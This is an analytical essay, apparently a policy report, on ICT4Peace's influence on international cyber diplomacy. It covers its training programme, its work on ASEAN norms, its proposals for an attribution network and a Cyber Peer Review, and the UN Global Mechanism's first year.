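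ICT4Peace described its role cautiously in 2013, writing that its experts had "been involved in or supported" the OSCE's work. Neither decision mentions the foundation. In statements attached to the second, Russia, the EU and the United States thank or praise delegations, successive chairs and the Secretariat, but not ICT4Peace. States seldom credit NGOs in such documents, so the omission does not rule out some influence. An OSCE web page also compares the measures to "pressure valves", an image used in the Zurich report, but the metaphor is too common to be good evidence of influence. The record shows that the foundation had access to the process and that some ideas appear in both its work and the OSCE's, but no measure clearly began with the foundation.

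### From Seoul to Bogotá

On 17 October 2013 ICT4Peace held a session for about 45 people at an intergovernmental conference on cyberspace in Seoul. The speakers came from Microsoft, the Internet Society and a centre on cybercrime law in developing countries. *Seoul Conference on Cyberspace 2013* (Kavanagh, 2013) reports a complaint, prompted by the Microsoft presentation, that diplomats concentrated on unlikely military scenarios and neglected everyday crime and theft. Participants also wanted training based on the needs developing countries had stated, and wanted more government departments, not just the security services, to join the talks. Stauffacher reported their conclusions to the full conference the next day.

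The foundation's training programme followed in September 2014, with funding from Britain, Germany and Switzerland. ICT4Peace (2014) called it the first of its kind. The foundation held the first course in Bogotá from 18 to 20 November with the Organization of American States (OAS) and the Colombian government. ICT4Peace reported that more than 50 diplomats, security officials and technical staff from 26 countries took part. In *International Security and Diplomacy in Cyberspace* (ICANN, 2014), a panellist from ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, put the number of countries at 27 and described a simulation exercise that Meyer directed.

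The standard course covers the UN talks and their regional counterparts, international law, the eleven norms, and confidence-building measures. It also covers national strategies and legislation and how to set up CERTs, and includes exercises adapted to the participants. Later versions added disinformation and hate speech.

ICT4Peace's courses in 2015 included one in Nairobi for 12 East African countries, one in The Hague before that year's global cyberspace conference, and one in Singapore in October. In 2016, it taught at the African Union in Addis Ababa and, in December, trained OSCE field staff in Vienna. In 2019 and 2020, it worked with the UN's disarmament office on three workshops that prepared African diplomats in New York and Geneva for the first OEWG and the parallel GGE. These workshops were probably the most direct use of the training, because every state can join an OEWG but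 some lack the specialist staff to take part effectively. The foundation's online school, the ICT4Peace Academy, grew out of five-day courses that it first tested in late 2020. In one of its later courses for the OAS, participants simulated an OEWG negotiation.

The programme had a Western slant, at least at first. The lecturers ICT4Peace named for Bogotá were its own advisers and people from the British and American governments, the OAS, the OSCE and the Red Cross. Michele Markoff, a senior State Department official on cyber issues, taught in Bogotá and was on the draft programme for Singapore. Officials from smaller countries were therefore learning about a negotiation partly from one of its main participants. Russia and China had also accepted the core texts, which limits the problem, but lecturers still had to choose how to explain the disputed parts.

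ICT4Peace's *International Cyber Security Policy and Diplomacy Capacity Building Program* (2023), which the foundation has since updated, lists about 40 courses and workshops between 2014 and 2024. Three were about misinformation rather than cyber diplomacy. The document gives no total for participants but recommends a limit of about 35 per workshop. If a typical course had 20 to 35 people, the programme had roughly 800 to 1,400 participants, counting repeat attendees each time they came.

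These figures measure activity. Accounts by ICANN and Vietnam's Ministry of Information and Communications (*Workshop on International Cyber Security Policy and Diplomacy for CLMV countries*, 2017) confirm that individual courses took place but do not evaluate them, and it is unclear whether any outside body has. A useful evaluation would check whether former participants later spoke or proposed text in the UN talks, and whether comparable states without training did so less.

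### ASEAN and the eleven norms

The case for a connection between the training and a later decision is strongest for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Twenty officials attended the October 2015 course in Singapore, according to ICT4Peace (2015). *Workshop on International Security and Diplomacy in Cyberspace for ASEAN Countries* (2015), a draft programme from RSIS, the Singaporean research school that co-organised the course, lists Tikk as the teacher of the session on norms. The GGE had agreed on the norms three months before the course.

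Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and ICT4Peace then held the first ASEAN Cyber Norms Workshop on 8 and 9 May 2017, according to the foundation's *Promoting Norms of Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace in Singapore*. Koh (2017), the agency's head, wrote that month in *Singapore's approach to international cyber cooperation* about plans for regular norms workshops under a S$10 million regional training programme. Koh mentions trainers from five foreign governments but not the foundation. However, the trade publication OpenGov Asia lists ICT4Peace, the US State Department and others as the programme's partners.

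That September, ASEAN ministers supported developing voluntary norms based on the 2015 GGE report, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *ASEAN Member States Affirm Importance of Closer Coordination of Cybersecurity Efforts* (2017). ICT4Peace's *2nd ASEAN Cyber Norms Workshop* (2018), an agenda for 26 and 27 June, includes recommendations for putting the norms into practice. Three months later, the ministers agreed to subscribe "in-principle" to all eleven norms, the agency announced in *ASEAN Member States Agree to Strengthen Cyber Coordination and Capacity-Building Efforts*.

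Singapore is a more likely cause than the workshops, though the sequence of events is consistent with the workshops having helped. Its government already supported the norms, paid for the regional programme and hosted the ministers. Other organisations were also teaching the subject. UNIDIR's *Preserving and Enhancing International Cyber Stability* (2023) describes a workshop for ASEAN members that the UN institute and the think tank CSIS held in Singapore in September 2017, just after the ministers met. ICT4Peace probably helped officials understand a policy that Singapore was already promoting.

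ASEAN later produced a checklist of steps for carrying out each norm. Singapore's agency reports in *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity in the Region* that it started the project with the UN's disarmament office in 2020. In the published checklist, ASEAN (2025) thanks the disarmament office and UNIDIR for their support.

### A global directory, and how far states use the measures

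The 2015 GGE recommended a directory of contact points for serious incidents, and the second OEWG launched a global one in May 2024. Participation is voluntary. States can name both a technical contact who understands the incident and a diplomatic contact who can help prevent a dispute over it. The Zurich workshop had called for contacts at operational and political levels in 2013, but so did the OSCE's eighth confidence-building measure, which governments agreed to that December.

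States need not publish the messages they exchange through a directory, so it is much easier to count the states in it than to find out how they use it. The OSCE's experience suggests that adopting measures is easier than using them. OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* records that states agreed in December 2016 to focus on using the sixteen measures in practice, and that their foreign ministers returned to the subject a year later. Contact points are also of little use against a state that intends the damage. Ukraine chaired the OSCE when it adopted the first set of measures, and Russia joined the consensus on both sets. Fifteen months after the second set, the NotPetya attack hit Ukraine, and several Western governments blamed the Russian military.

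Recent research on Southeast Asia also finds work left to do. RSIS's *Southeast Asia's Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (2025) credits the region with considerable progress on norms and confidence-building, but still lists stronger transparency and communication mechanisms among its priorities. Priyandita (2026) finds the capacity of ASEAN's eleven members "starkly uneven" and warns that the norms checklist could become an annual box-ticking exercise. *After the Checklist*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy specialists, proposes that willing members pool their forensic skills, starting with cases involving criminals and proxies. The Zurich participants had suggested joint forensic teams in 2013, but the OSCE's states did not adopt the idea.

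## How does ICT4Peace want states held to account, and in what forum?

Contact points and training help governments that want to keep to the norms. They do little about a government that accepts a norm in New York and then breaks it. ICT4Peace's argument for reviewing what states do runs as follows:

1. In 2015 UN members agreed to be guided by the eleven norms.
2. States still carry out operations that breach them.
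3. No international body examines how individual states behave in cyberspace.
4. Without such a body, the norms will have little effect.

The first step is sound. For the second step, Meyer relied on media reports of operations during the first OEWG, and considered several of these operations "in direct contravention" of the norms. He is probably right about some of them, but an accused government could use the legal condition in the infrastructure norm to dispute the accusation. On the third step, Meyer (2025) adds in *The Weaponization of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* that the Security Council cannot fill the gap, because its five permanent members can veto action against themselves. Governments do accuse and punish each other over cyber operations, but the accusing government then also investigates and judges the case.

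The fourth step needs the most support. In February 2021 the foundation told the OEWG that "experience has shown" that states are unlikely to respect norms without an accountability mechanism, but it gave no examples. A government that expects a large military advantage may break a norm whether or not anyone reviews its conduct. So the argument depends on what reviewers could find out and what consequences a state would face for ignoring their findings.

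### A network to establish who did it

Nobody can review a state's conduct without knowing which operations it was responsible for. In *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace*, Droz and Stauffacher (2018) argued that laws and norms only work if somebody detects violations and attributes them beyond reasonable doubt. Serge Droz ran a security company's incident response team and sat on the board of FIRST. At the time, security companies and national agencies did most of the detection and attribution, but they used different methods, names for the same hackers and ways of stating how confident they were.

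Droz and Stauffacher proposed a network of governments, companies, universities and civil society groups to investigate cyberattacks. Some experts wanted an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes, but Droz and Stauffacher thought the comparison failed because a nuclear programme needs factories and gives off radiation, while a handful of people in a room can launch a large cyberattack. Each member of the network would investigate independently under common guidelines, then submit its conclusions to the others for review. A coordinating office might announce the results but would not investigate. Other members, and ideally any capable outsider, should be able to replicate a published analysis.

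The paper ends with eleven sets of open questions, one of which covers how the peer review would work. The foundation also wavered on the form. In August 2019 ICT4Peace asked the OEWG to develop "a neutral, international cyber attribution agency", which sounds more like the central body that Droz and Stauffacher had argued against. By December Meyer was calling it a "mechanism", possibly under UN auspices.

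Later in August 2019, the foundation held a two-day workshop on the idea with support from the German government. The more than twenty participants agreed that the network was worth pursuing, but Eggenschwiler's *Meeting Report* describes its organisation as still "fairly elusive". The participants preferred establishing facts to assigning blame, and wanted to keep governments out of some stages of an investigation. RAND Corporation experts, cited by Droz and Stauffacher, had gone further in 2017 by recommending a body with no state members, because governments might have to conceal their methods and sources for political reasons.

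In the Internet Governance Project's *Just the facts* (2019), researchers who had attended the workshop objected that fact-finding only collects data. They argued that someone still has to form hypotheses, test them and interpret the results, and that peer review at the end cannot replace this work. The CyberPeace Institute, another Geneva NGO, welcomed the network but asked who has the legitimacy to hold anyone accountable when cyberspace has no final arbiter.

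States have more specific reasons for distrust. A speaker at *Meeting on cyber accountability* (2019), a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, said the network was inspired by the independent laboratories that analyse samples after a chemical or biological incident. But a laboratory can identify a nerve agent without knowing who released it, whereas the main question in a cyber investigation is who was responsible. The best evidence of that may be an intercepted call or an informant's report, and the speaker acknowledged that intelligence agencies usually hold such evidence. They would be unlikely to share it with a network that includes rival governments. The other members could then check only the technical evidence, which a skilled attacker can fake.

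An accused state could allege bias by pointing to the nationality of the members who found against it. Droz and Stauffacher expected a mixed membership to make such complaints "hard to sustain", but that depends on who joins, and they left membership open.

In February 2020 the foundation told the OEWG that it had launched a pilot. It does not seem to have published any results, and its January 2026 list of main proposals does not include the network. Some states have liked the general idea. *Towards a regular institutional dialogue on international ICT security* (Mráz, Kastelic and Persi Paoli, 2024) includes an international attribution mechanism among the functions that had been proposed for a permanent UN forum.

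### The Cyber Peer Review

The foundation's most developed proposal is the Cyber Peer Review, which it announced at the OEWG's February 2020 session and published on 1 March. Its model is the UN Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review. There, governments question every UN member about its human rights record about once every four and a half years, and NGOs can submit evidence. The cyber version would at first cover only states that had declared that their armed forces or foreign intelligence agencies could carry out offensive operations. The foundation estimated that there were about 30 of them and suggested reviewing each one every year, in six stages:

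1. The state reports on its foreign cyber activity and on how it implements the norms.
2. Other stakeholders send in their own information about its conduct.
3. A secretariat publishes both online.
4. Three states from outside the reviewed group meet the state for half a day, then write findings and recommendations.
5. The state may reply in writing.
6. An oversight body, such as the General Assembly's First Committee, holds a one-hour webcast hearing, at which the state, other governments and stakeholders can speak.

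How long this would take depends on how many states are in the group. Meyer wrote in October 2025 that about forty states had cyber units in their armed forces, most of them considered capable of offensive operations. This figure gives an idea of how the group might grow, although a state can have such a unit without declaring an offensive capability.

| States reviewed | Reviews a year | Half-day sessions | One-hour hearings |
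|---|---|---|---|
| 30, every year | 30 | 15 days | 30 hours |
| 40, every year | 40 | 20 days | 40 hours |
| All 193, every four and a half years | about 43 | about 21 days | about 43 hours |

Fifteen days of sessions is manageable because different trios could meet at the same time. The hearings are harder to fit in. The Global Mechanism's plenary in July 2026 had nine meetings, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. At the UN's usual three hours each, that is 27 hours for the whole agenda, so even 30 hearings would need a week of their own. The foundation hoped to limit costs by using an existing body and suggested that companies might contribute to a fund, though some of them would presumably be selling security products to the governments under review.

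The reviewers would also be busy, since thirty reviews need 90 panel places, filled from the 163 states outside the group. Keeping the cyber powers off the panels stops them from judging each other, but leaves the questioning to states with less experience of cyber operations. Some of these states rely on aid or protection from the state they would be questioning.

### Would it work?

Reviewing only states that declare offensive capabilities penalises openness. Meyer notes that Canada has dropped the euphemism "active cyber defence" and now acknowledges that it has offensive capabilities. Under the 2020 proposal, that acknowledgement would have subjected Canada to an annual review, while a state that kept the same capabilities secret would have avoided one. This also discourages the transparency about offensive doctrine that the foundation itself requests. Reviewing every UN member on the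 human rights timetable would solve the problem and take about as much effort as reviewing forty states a year, but each state would face questions far less often.

Covert operations are a bigger difficulty, because no government will list them in its report. Nobody has officially claimed even Stuxnet. The second stage is meant to help by letting security companies and victims submit what they know, and the attribution network was supposed to supply evidence too. Without the network, the panel would often have no way to decide between an accusation and a denial. It could still ask useful questions about policy, such as who authorises an operation, whether lawyers check it against the norms, and what happens to software vulnerabilities that an agency discovers. A state can answer these without admitting to any operation, so the review would probably be better at exposing missing safeguards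 than at exposing attacks.

A reviewed state could also ignore the findings, since the proposal includes no penalty. The same is true of the Universal Periodic Review. Even when a government follows other states' recommendations there, it is hard to know whether the review caused the change.

Governments are likely to go easy on their allies, but they may also take an ally's criticism more seriously than the same criticism from a rival. If they do, the panels have the wrong members, because Britain and Australia have both declared offensive capabilities and so could not sit on a panel reviewing the United States. They would have to make their points in the one-hour hearing.

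A powerful state may also stay away. *A packed Third Committee session, the US snubbing its UPR* (2026), a newsletter from the human rights NGO ISHR, reports that the United States skipped its own Universal Periodic Review. If a well-established review of all states cannot secure American attendance, a new one about secret military operations would have difficulty doing so.

Despite these objections, the proposal has some value. Most of the benefit would come from its effect on states that care about their reputation and have been careless about safeguards. Meyer has suggested that governments could also call out bad behaviour in the Global Mechanism, but he expects accused states to dismiss such charges as disinformation. They could dismiss a panel's findings in the same way, though less easily if its members came from three neutral countries.

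### The national survey and the case for voluntary reporting

Australia and Mexico proposed a milder measure to the first OEWG, a "National Survey of Implementation" of the 2015 resolution. States would regularly report what they had done to put the norms into practice. The group's 2021 report suggested that states might use the survey "on a voluntary basis", and mentioned it only in connection with capacity-building. Meyer still considered it the only substantive proposal the report endorsed.

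The survey avoids most of the problems of the peer review, since any state can complete it and nobody has to discuss secret operations. It also helps a government find out what it has not yet done, but the government assesses itself. ICT4Peace supported such reporting as one input to a peer review, where others could ask about the answers.

The argument for leaving reporting voluntary is that the norms are voluntary. Digital Watch's *Regular institutional dialogue* (2021) reports Iran's argument that accountability requires a legally binding instrument. There is some logic in this, but the Universal Periodic Review also covers voluntary pledges, and a state can be asked whether it kept a promise that isn't in a treaty. Interest in monitoring also extends beyond the West. In the same discussion, India said that a permanent UN dialogue would make it possible to monitor the agreed norms.

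The argument for consensus is stronger. Mráz and Filipová (2026), in *Regular Institutional Dialogue*, recount how the Assembly set up parallel groups in 2018 by voting for competing resolutions, one passed by 119 votes to 46 and the other by 138 to 12, and how the duplication strained smaller delegations. A majority could likewise create a review that the most active cyber powers then boycott. Meyer himself recognises the "great benefit" of a text that every state supports. But consensus also allows a state with something to hide to block the body that would investigate it.

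### A committee, a programme and a mechanism

In 2020 ICT4Peace called for a "Committee on Cyber Security" under the General Assembly, which could host a yearly review. A UN "Office of Cyber Affairs" would serve as the committee's secretariat. ICT4Peace cited the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space as a model and argued that cyberspace is at least as important as outer space for global security and prosperity. By January 2022 it was also suggesting that the committee could help coordinate cyber work across four of the Assembly's main committees.

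About 50 states proposed a Programme of Action, loosely based on a 2001 UN programme on small arms. It would bring the UN's cyber work into one permanent forum. Meyer called it the most practical proposal put to the first OEWG, but it lacked universal support, so the 2021 report only noted it and called for further work. That was one of his two main disappointments with the report. The other, which he called a "fundamental deficiency", was that the word "accountability" did not appear in it. He thought the section on norms was "treading water" but credited the group with modest progress overall.

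The programme's supporters were partly responsible for the delay. They had 53 co-sponsors by November 2021 but made a joint statement instead of putting a resolution to the Assembly, possibly because they feared losing a vote. Meyer (2021), in *Cyber Security at UN GA’s First Committee 2021*, complained that they could not agree whether they wanted an "instrument", a "mechanism", a "forum" or a "framework". He was still asking for clarification two years later. Meyer (2023), in *Statement by Paul Meyer, Senior Advisor, ICT4Peace to ODA/EUISS Consultations*, wanted the programme to specify a standing forum, with its own secretariat, that would periodically review how states implement their commitments.

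Russia and Iran preferred another temporary working group. After the first year of the second OEWG, the Assembly again adopted rival resolutions, one backing the Programme of Action and the other stating that the OEWG must settle the matter by consensus. Few delegations wanted to return to parallel groups, so the two camps moved towards a single design that took elements from both and had a name associated with neither, the "Global Mechanism".

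| | ICT4Peace's committee | Programme of Action, early version | Global Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Standing committee | Permanent forum with regular meetings | Permanent, in five-year cycles |
| Membership | Not specified; the outer space committee excludes some UN members | All UN members | All UN members |
| Secretariat | New Office of Cyber Affairs | UNODA, UNIDIR or both | UNODA |
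| Working groups | Not specified | Occasional thematic sessions | Two thematic groups, on security challenges and capacity-building |
| Decision rule | Not specified; the outer space committee uses consensus | Consensus, under the 2021 OEWG report's guidance for any future forum | Consensus |
| Review function | Forum for states' reports; the peer review was a separate proposal | Periodic review conferences | Review conference on the Mechanism itself; no review of individual states |

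ICT4Peace got the permanent forum it wanted, but not the new office or the review. The lack of an office matters less than the lack of a review, because UNODA can organise meetings and publish reports. Modelling the forum on the outer space committee would not have removed the veto either.

Meyer was more positive about the 2025 report than he had been in 2021. He praised the Chair's skill in finding compromises and wrote that nobody should underestimate the creation of a permanent UN forum. He also listed practical gains, including the contact directory and a checklist for implementing the norms. But he found that states had often honoured the norms "in the breach", and saw the same "accountability deficit" as before. He hopes the Mechanism will take on peer review.

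### The Mechanism's first year

States met on 30 and 31 March 2026 to organise the Global Mechanism's work and elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, to chair it for 2026 and 2027. Russia criticised the process before the election but did not block her, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The session ended without agreement on the agenda for the plenaries or on who would lead the thematic groups. Iran and Russia wanted López's draft agenda changed to match the agreed mandate precisely, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, while others supported the draft.

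In April, Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that if states read consensus as unanimity, the Mechanism could become as slow as the OEWG. In July, states adopted the agendas for 2026 and 2027 without objection. López appointed Australia and Egypt to lead the group on security challenges, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the one on capacity-building. Nicaragua and Venezuela, among others, argued that such appointments need the explicit consent of all member states. Delegations also debated the norms and their implementation, but this did not lead to a peer review.

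*The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an analysis from the EU-funded research project EU Cyber Direct, points out that the Mechanism, because it is permanent, lacks the deadlines that forced states in the OEWG to agree on something. Pressure would instead have to come from regular meetings at which states show what they have implemented. But attending those meetings does not oblige a state to show anything, and the foundation's peer review was meant to fill that gap.

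To prepare for the thematic groups' first meetings in December, López has proposed topics, begun assembling a pool of experts and, in mid-November, circulated guiding questions. One group will discuss emerging threats and technologies that affect critical infrastructure. The other will discuss the basic capacities states need to protect that infrastructure and implement the agreed framework. Stakeholders can take part, but the groups are informal and cannot make decisions.

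The first group could discuss how states have behaved towards each other's infrastructure, though its topic does not require it to. Creating another group to review conduct would take consensus. States can next reconsider the whole structure at the first review conference. Meyer expects it in 2031, while Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* puts it in 2030, which fits a five-year cycle that began in 2026. Governments that want a peer review sooner could begin by reviewing each other without a UN decision.
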